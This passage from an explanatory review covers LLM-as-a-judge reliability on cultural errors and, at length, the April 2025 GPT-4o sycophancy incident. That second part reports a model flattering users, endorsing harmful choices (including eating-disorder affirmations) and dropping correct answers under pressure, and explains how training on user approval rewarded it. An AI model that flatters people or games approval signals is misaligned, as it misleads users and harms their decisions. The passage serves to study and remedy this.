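Another option is to train a judge to find cultural errors. *ExCAM* (2026) describes a family of models trained to write reports that give the faulty words, the type of error, its severity and an explanation. The training material comes from nine existing tests, and the researchers treat the human-checked answers in them as free of cultural errors. Such a judge will learn to recognise thick errors only if the people who checked those answers looked for them.

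### How much the models found and people missed

The *JuICE* dataset also shows how much people overlook. Each person marked at most 2.3 errors per answer on average, and the other person accepted about 76% of these marks. Two people reading 1,050 answers therefore contributed at most about 3,600 of the 7,470 errors, so the two model judges must have found at least half of the errors without human help.

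By the same averages, a person working alone would have a precision of about 0.76 but a recall of at most 0.24, for an F1 of about 0.37. Five of the ten judges had a higher F1. This comparison favours the models, because other models supplied so many of the errors they had to find. On the errors found by people, the best judge's recall was 0.48. The researchers don't report how often one rater independently marked an error that the other had marked, so it's unclear whether a second native speaker would do better or worse.

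Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors people found, compared with 39.1% of those Gemini 3 Pro found and 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found. But Gemini marked nearly five errors per answer, and people accepted most of them, so it found roughly as many thick errors as the two people combined. Although models can detect thick errors, they often miss the particular ones that native speakers notice, so a team that wants to catch most thick errors needs both native speakers and models.

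The judges' measured precision is probably too low as well. When people checked Gemini 3 Pro's marks, they agreed with about 89% of them, but only 46% of the marks made by its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the dataset. Native speakers never checked the successor's marks, so any real error that it marked and everyone else had missed counted as a false alarm.

The raters accepted the models' marks more often than each other's. This may be because the models marked more straightforward language mistakes, which are easy to confirm. But the models' fluent explanations may also have persuaded raters too readily, as GPT-4's explanations may have swayed some of MT-Bench's graders.

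Requiring both people to agree removed about a quarter of the errors that people marked, and 36% of those in the American answers. Some of the discarded marks were surely mistaken or matters of taste, but others may have depended on a custom that only one of the two people knew. As with the safety ratings in DICES, requiring agreement can discard an objection that only some groups would raise, and thick errors seem especially likely to be lost this way.

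The raters were also a narrow group, recruited mainly through universities and Prolific. All ten Koreans were under 35 and nine were women, while 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. Only the American group included anyone over 44. Older people might have noticed other errors, or disagreed that some of those in the dataset were errors.

Gemini 3.1 Pro helped prepare the data on which it later came first. It rewrote the explanations, adjusted which words were marked, merged duplicates and sorted the errors into categories. The researchers found added details in two of the 200 rewritten errors they checked, and no mistakes in 50 decisions about duplicates. That makes serious distortion unlikely, but the model's first place is less certain. When only errors that people had found counted as correct, Gemma 4 had the highest F1 at 0.26, with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.25. These scores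 are low partly because marking an error that only the models had found counted as a false alarm.

There seem to be no published JuICE results for newer judges, such as GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

### Fluent answers about Igbo customs

A model judge that assesses language well can still assess culture badly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends testing the two separately, citing evidence that model judges agree less with people about answers that involve cultural nuances.

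*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the culture of the Igbo, whose language has about 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria. Its 296 questions draw on knowledge from Igbo communities, such as what it means to a family when a kola nut breaks into five parts. Models answered 59 of them in their own words, with the question in either English or Igbo. A native-speaking linguist scored each answer from 0 to 2 on four qualities. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1,238 of the same answers, none of which it had written.

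The kappa in this table is weighted by the size of each disagreement:

| Quality | Kappa | Rank correlation | Linguist's average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Fit to the situation | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| Cultural accuracy | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Cultural depth | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

The model judge's scores for language nearly matched the linguist's. On fit, the judge ranked the answers in much the same order but scored them about twice as high. On cultural accuracy, it gave many points to answers that the linguist considered worthless. For gpt-oss-120b, the judge's average was 1.11 and the linguist's was 0.07.

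Gemini may have judged poorly because it didn't know the customs well enough to recognise a wrong explanation. It got 97% of these questions right when it could choose from four options. When it had to explain the custom itself, the linguist rated only 26% of its answers fully correct, though that was by far the best result of the eight models. Since it did so well at multiple choice, it might have judged better with the correct answer in front of it.

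The agreement on language is less impressive than it looks. Two small Llama models often repeated the same words over and over when the question was in Igbo, and a judge can agree with a linguist quite well just by telling such output from normal sentences. The low kappas for accuracy and depth may also be misleading, because the linguist gave nearly every answer a 0, which can depress kappa. The difference between the averages is better evidence that the judge was too lenient.

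Only one person scored the answers, so we can't tell how far two Igbo speakers would have agreed. The instructions were also to choose the lower score when in doubt, which may have widened the gap. The linguist's accuracy and depth scores were identical on every answer, so these two rows amount to a single human judgement. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old judge by now, so we can't predict from this study how a current model would do, but the study is a good reason to test a judge's cultural knowledge separately from its language skills.

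### Quotations from Soviet comedies

A newer study, *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026), used current models and gave the judge some human help. It looked at translations of five Soviet comedies, many of whose lines Russian speakers still quote in everyday life. The study took 71 of these lines from polls in which hundreds of people had named their favourites.

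In one film, a tsar's banquet has heaps of real caviar, but the dish presented as an overseas delicacy is "eggplant caviar", the Russian name for a cheap tinned vegetable spread. The joke works because Soviet viewers had plenty of the spread and little real caviar. A literal translation loses the joke because "eggplant caviar" could sound to an English speaker like a real kind of caviar.

The researchers had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 translate each film with six different kinds of help. These ranged from none to a list of the famous lines, an explanation of why each was difficult, and finally an approved translation. Zamaraeva, a native Russian speaker who has worked as a translator, scored the famous lines without knowing which model or kind of help had produced them. The researchers then checked whether Claude Sonnet 5.5, as a judge, ranked the six versions of each film as she had.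 These are the average correlations:

| What the judge received | GPT-6 Sol's translations | Claude Opus 5.5's translations |
|---|---|---|
| The whole film | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| The famous lines, with explanations and approved translations | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The same, leaving out versions whose translator had the approved translations | 0.67 | 0.52 |

A judge that read the whole film did no better than chance at ranking the versions, partly because the human scores covered only 71 lines across five films, too few to affect an overall score much. The judge may have been right about the rest. But in an earlier set of translations, the researchers found that most of the whole-film judge's complaints about famous lines were unreasonably harsh, and many were about wordings identical or close to the approved ones.

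With the explanations and approved translations, the judge agreed with Zamaraeva much more. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the explanations and how much from ignoring the rest of the film, because the researchers didn't test a model judge on the famous lines without help. Three specialised translation-scoring programs, tested on the lines alone, agreed with her no better than chance and tended to give higher scores to literal translations.

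Even with help, the judge was much less reliable on individual lines, with a correlation of 0.44 with Zamaraeva's scores. In one film, a drunken lecturer says that five stars are best, alluding to the grades of Soviet cognac. The judge seldom marked down translations that lost the allusion. Elsewhere, a crook with a bandage over one eye is called Kutuzov, after a one-eyed Russian general, and Claude Opus changed the name to Nelson. The judge called this a legitimate substitution, but when two translations differed only in the name, it recorded a major error only for Nelson.

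The study also has only one human grader for English, who had approved the explanations. Both she and the judge could have favoured translations that followed them. Her scores for translations by GPT-5.2, an older model, suggest that this bias is a greater concern with the judge. For one film, she rated the versions made with explanations the worst because they contained new mistakes, while the judge rated them the best among those made without approved translations.

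Models are getting better at finding such lines for themselves. With web search, GPT-5.2 found 29 of the 71 and correctly explained 17, GPT-6 Sol found 53 and explained 40, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 58 and explained 47. Search probably helps less with why a character in a Bangladeshi story should stop at a tea stall, because few people have written about that, while fans write about famous film quotations online.

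Current models are also much better at using an explanation when given one. GPT-5.2, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 all wrote "caviar" every time when they had no warning about the eggplant joke. With the warning, GPT-5.2 still wrote it in 11 of 14 translations, while the other two never did.

Zamaraeva and colleagues prepared the explanations and approved translations in less than one working day per film, with a model writing the drafts. That is little work if a team will reuse them, as the researchers did for more than a thousand translations. Preparing them is less practical for a chatbot that writes a new story for every user, because a native speaker would first have to read each story to find what needs explaining.

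## The flattering GPT-4o update that users approved

Native speakers notice errors that others miss because they know what a good answer would look like. A chatbot's users have a similar advantage because they know why they asked a question and whether the answer helped. OpenAI lets ChatGPT's users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that it had trained partly on those clicks. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

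Some of the results were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT's suggestions included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April 2025, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, from 2 May, gives more detail.

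In one stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, and a program scores them using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, made changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

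A simplified example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a user describes a plan to spend all their savings on a restaurant, and the program scores each possible answer as

$$\text{score} = (1-w) \times \text{main signal} + w \times \text{user approval}$$

The main signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of user approval ($w$) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
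|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

If two changes each add ten percentage points to the weight, the flattering answer overtakes the frank one only when both are made. OpenAI has not published the real weights or said what happened when it trained the model without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product.

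OpenAI's expert testers also chat with each new model before release. Some said this one felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet none of its release tests measured it. The company therefore had only a few testers' impressions to weigh against favourable numbers, and it went with the numbers. Running the A/B test on more users wouldn't have helped, because it would have measured the approval rate more precisely without showing why users approved.

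OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What a click leaves out

A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer just after reading it. The person with the restaurant plan may not learn for a year whether the encouragement was good advice, and nobody will ask them for a rating then.

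Each click also rates only one answer, while sycophancy is easier to see across many. A chatbot that calls a user's business plan brilliant may be right, but the user can't see whether it says the same about every plan, which would make the praise worthless.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of this problem in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used a model to find conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. They also found about 50 cases in which people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Each kind of severe risk appeared in fewer than one conversation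 in a thousand, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

### Confident answers hide errors

Raters can miss errors even when researchers pay them to look for them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious or assertive, or left their style alone. Crowd workers from Prolific marked the errors, and the researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

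| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported fewer errors as the answers became more assertive, while the researchers found more. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the increase they found could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large for that. The researchers may have been stricter than the workers in general, but this wouldn't explain why the gap depended on tone.

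The workers weren't simply careless. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes included an answer to a different prompt, and workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. The instructions also told workers to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. But they earned 60p for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which means they typically spent less than three minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error.

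A single overall score reflected factual errors even less. In the related experiment, one group of workers marked errors and another scored the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while getting a fact wrong lowered it much less. Scores for quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68, though this could be partly because good answers sound more assertive. A developer who trains a model on such scores may make its answers sound more assertive without improving them, as may also happen with the length and formatting that win votes on Arena.

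### Ratings that follow expectations

What people have heard about a model can also affect how they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people from Prolific to one of six GPT and Claude models. Each person first saw a web page that described their model accurately or passed it off as a better or worse one from the same family. They then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

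Before starting the three tasks, people who were told to expect a better model than they would get rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for those told to expect a worse one. The gap narrowed after the tasks but didn't close. The quality of their work depended on the actual model, not on how it was described.

The researchers then looked at what predicted the change in each person's impression, measured with two questionnaires. A coefficient of 0.5 here means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor changed their rating by half a standard deviation more.

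| Predictor | Usefulness and ease of use | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence in working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality differed significantly from zero. This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests, because asking whether a model met someone's expectations is close to asking whether their opinion of it rose or fell. GPT-5 also scored the finished work, but its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better, so noise in the scores could hide a real effect of quality.

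Morabito and colleagues argue that votes on sites such as Arena also partly measure users' expectations. But Arena hides the models' names until people have voted, which should remove most of this effect. An A/B test has similar protection if users don't know which version they have. Hiding the name doesn't protect against flattery, though, because the flattery is in the answer.

### Do people prefer flattery?

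*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. People rated the endorsing version's answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more strongly that they had been in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and rated the endorsing answers up to 15% higher in quality.

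None of the experiments included a neutral version. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues say they told the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people had presumably behaved quite well in their conflicts, so they had good reason to rate that version low.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a fairer comparison. Each of 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected if all three were equally appealing. The people who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

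However, more flattery doesn't keep raising approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to make OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini more objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with the unmodified model. They first tested how often each version's final answer was right after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

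| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Respect, compared with objective version | Satisfaction, compared with objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Unmodified | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the objective version least, but they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the unmodified one. The strongly sycophantic version abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure, but its ratings didn't reflect this, partly because the raters were discussing matters of opinion and had few wrong answers to notice. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have objected to the objective version's tone more than to its disagreement.

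Naveed and Fain also had 198 people each write two emails with feedback from one of the versions. The finished emails were about equally good in all four groups, according to a model judge, so approval didn't predict how useful the feedback was either.

People showed a similar preference in older votes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three models to grade 14,201 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and another collection of human preferences. All three rated the preferred answers as more agreeable, on average, than the rejected ones. Agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways. The models' estimates of how many answers were inappropriately agreeable ranged from 31% to 42%.

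### Model judges may like flattery more

Replacing users with a model judge could make the problem worse. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They used a model to produce two answers to each question that differed mainly in how much they flattered the user. Three model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time. Three human raters voted on each pair, and they chose the flattering answer only about half the time.

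These people may have shown no preference for flattery because they were judging answers to someone else's question, whereas the people in Cheng and colleagues' live chats were hearing about their own behaviour. This suggests that hired raters could catch flattery that users reward. The flattery in this experiment may also have been too obvious to appeal to anyone, as in one example that praised the user's "insightful question" about the benefits of exercise.

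A model judge can do better if it is explicitly told to assess flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 read whole conversations and rated them from 1 to 9, with 5 meaning neither criticism nor flattery. It gave higher ratings to chatbots that researchers had deliberately made sycophantic than to any ordinary model. That was an easy test, but OpenAI had no release test of this kind in April 2025.

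### What only users can find

User feedback also helped to expose the fault, which OpenAI's own tests had missed. OpenAI was monitoring the feedback over the weekend after the release and recognised the problem within two days. The company says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

No hired panel can match the scale of real use. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, while the HUMAINE study recruited 23,404 people in total. If one user in a thousand rated one answer a week, OpenAI would get 500,000 ratings a week without paying raters.

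Scale matters most for rare faults. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong. A trial of 5,000 conversations has only a 39% chance of including even one:

$$1 - 0.9999^{5000} \approx 0.39$$

If each of the 500 million users had one conversation a week, about 50,000 conversations would go wrong every week. Some of those users would complain, and people can explain what happened in a written complaint but not with a click.

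Users also bring problems that a test designer wouldn't think of. OpenAI said the incident made it fully recognise how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) looks at what people wrote online about ChatGPT's flattery. Some users had stopped trusting its feedback because it would approve of anything, while others, including a mental health professional, defended its affirming approach.

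### Remedies

One of the cheapest remedies is to ask raters more specific questions. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people saw a chatbot that was either high or low in sycophancy, then answered questions about particular kinds of sycophancy, such as uncritical agreement. The average scores for the two kinds of chatbot were 2.3 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. People can therefore recognise sycophancy when asked about it, at least when the difference is large.

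Specific questions can also change the overall score. In Hosking and colleagues' study, workers who checked an answer for a list of errors before scoring it gave scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of workers who hadn't seen the list. The list can't help with errors that workers overlook, and telling them to look up facts wasn't enough. They would probably need more time, or someone to find the evidence for them.

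In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering advice was no less persuasive in a neutral, machine-like tone than in a warm one. People rated the advice lower when they believed an AI had written it, but it affected their judgement of the conflict just as much.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models, the programs that score answers during training, by giving them extra examples in which the flattering, vague or padded answer was marked as worse. Across five such biases, this lowered the models' average rate of disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

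Developers could also ask for ratings later, when people know how the advice turned out. OpenAI said in its first account that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but neither account includes a test of this. Delayed ratings could catch the regret that Sharma and colleagues saw, although fewer people would probably respond.

OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its expert testers. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B test results are good. For some updates, it planned an extra stage in which volunteers try the model early and give direct feedback.

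These changes have not made OpenAI's models neutral. In Naveed and Fain's tests, unmodified GPT-5.4-mini chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time. A model unaffected by the opinion would do so about half the time.
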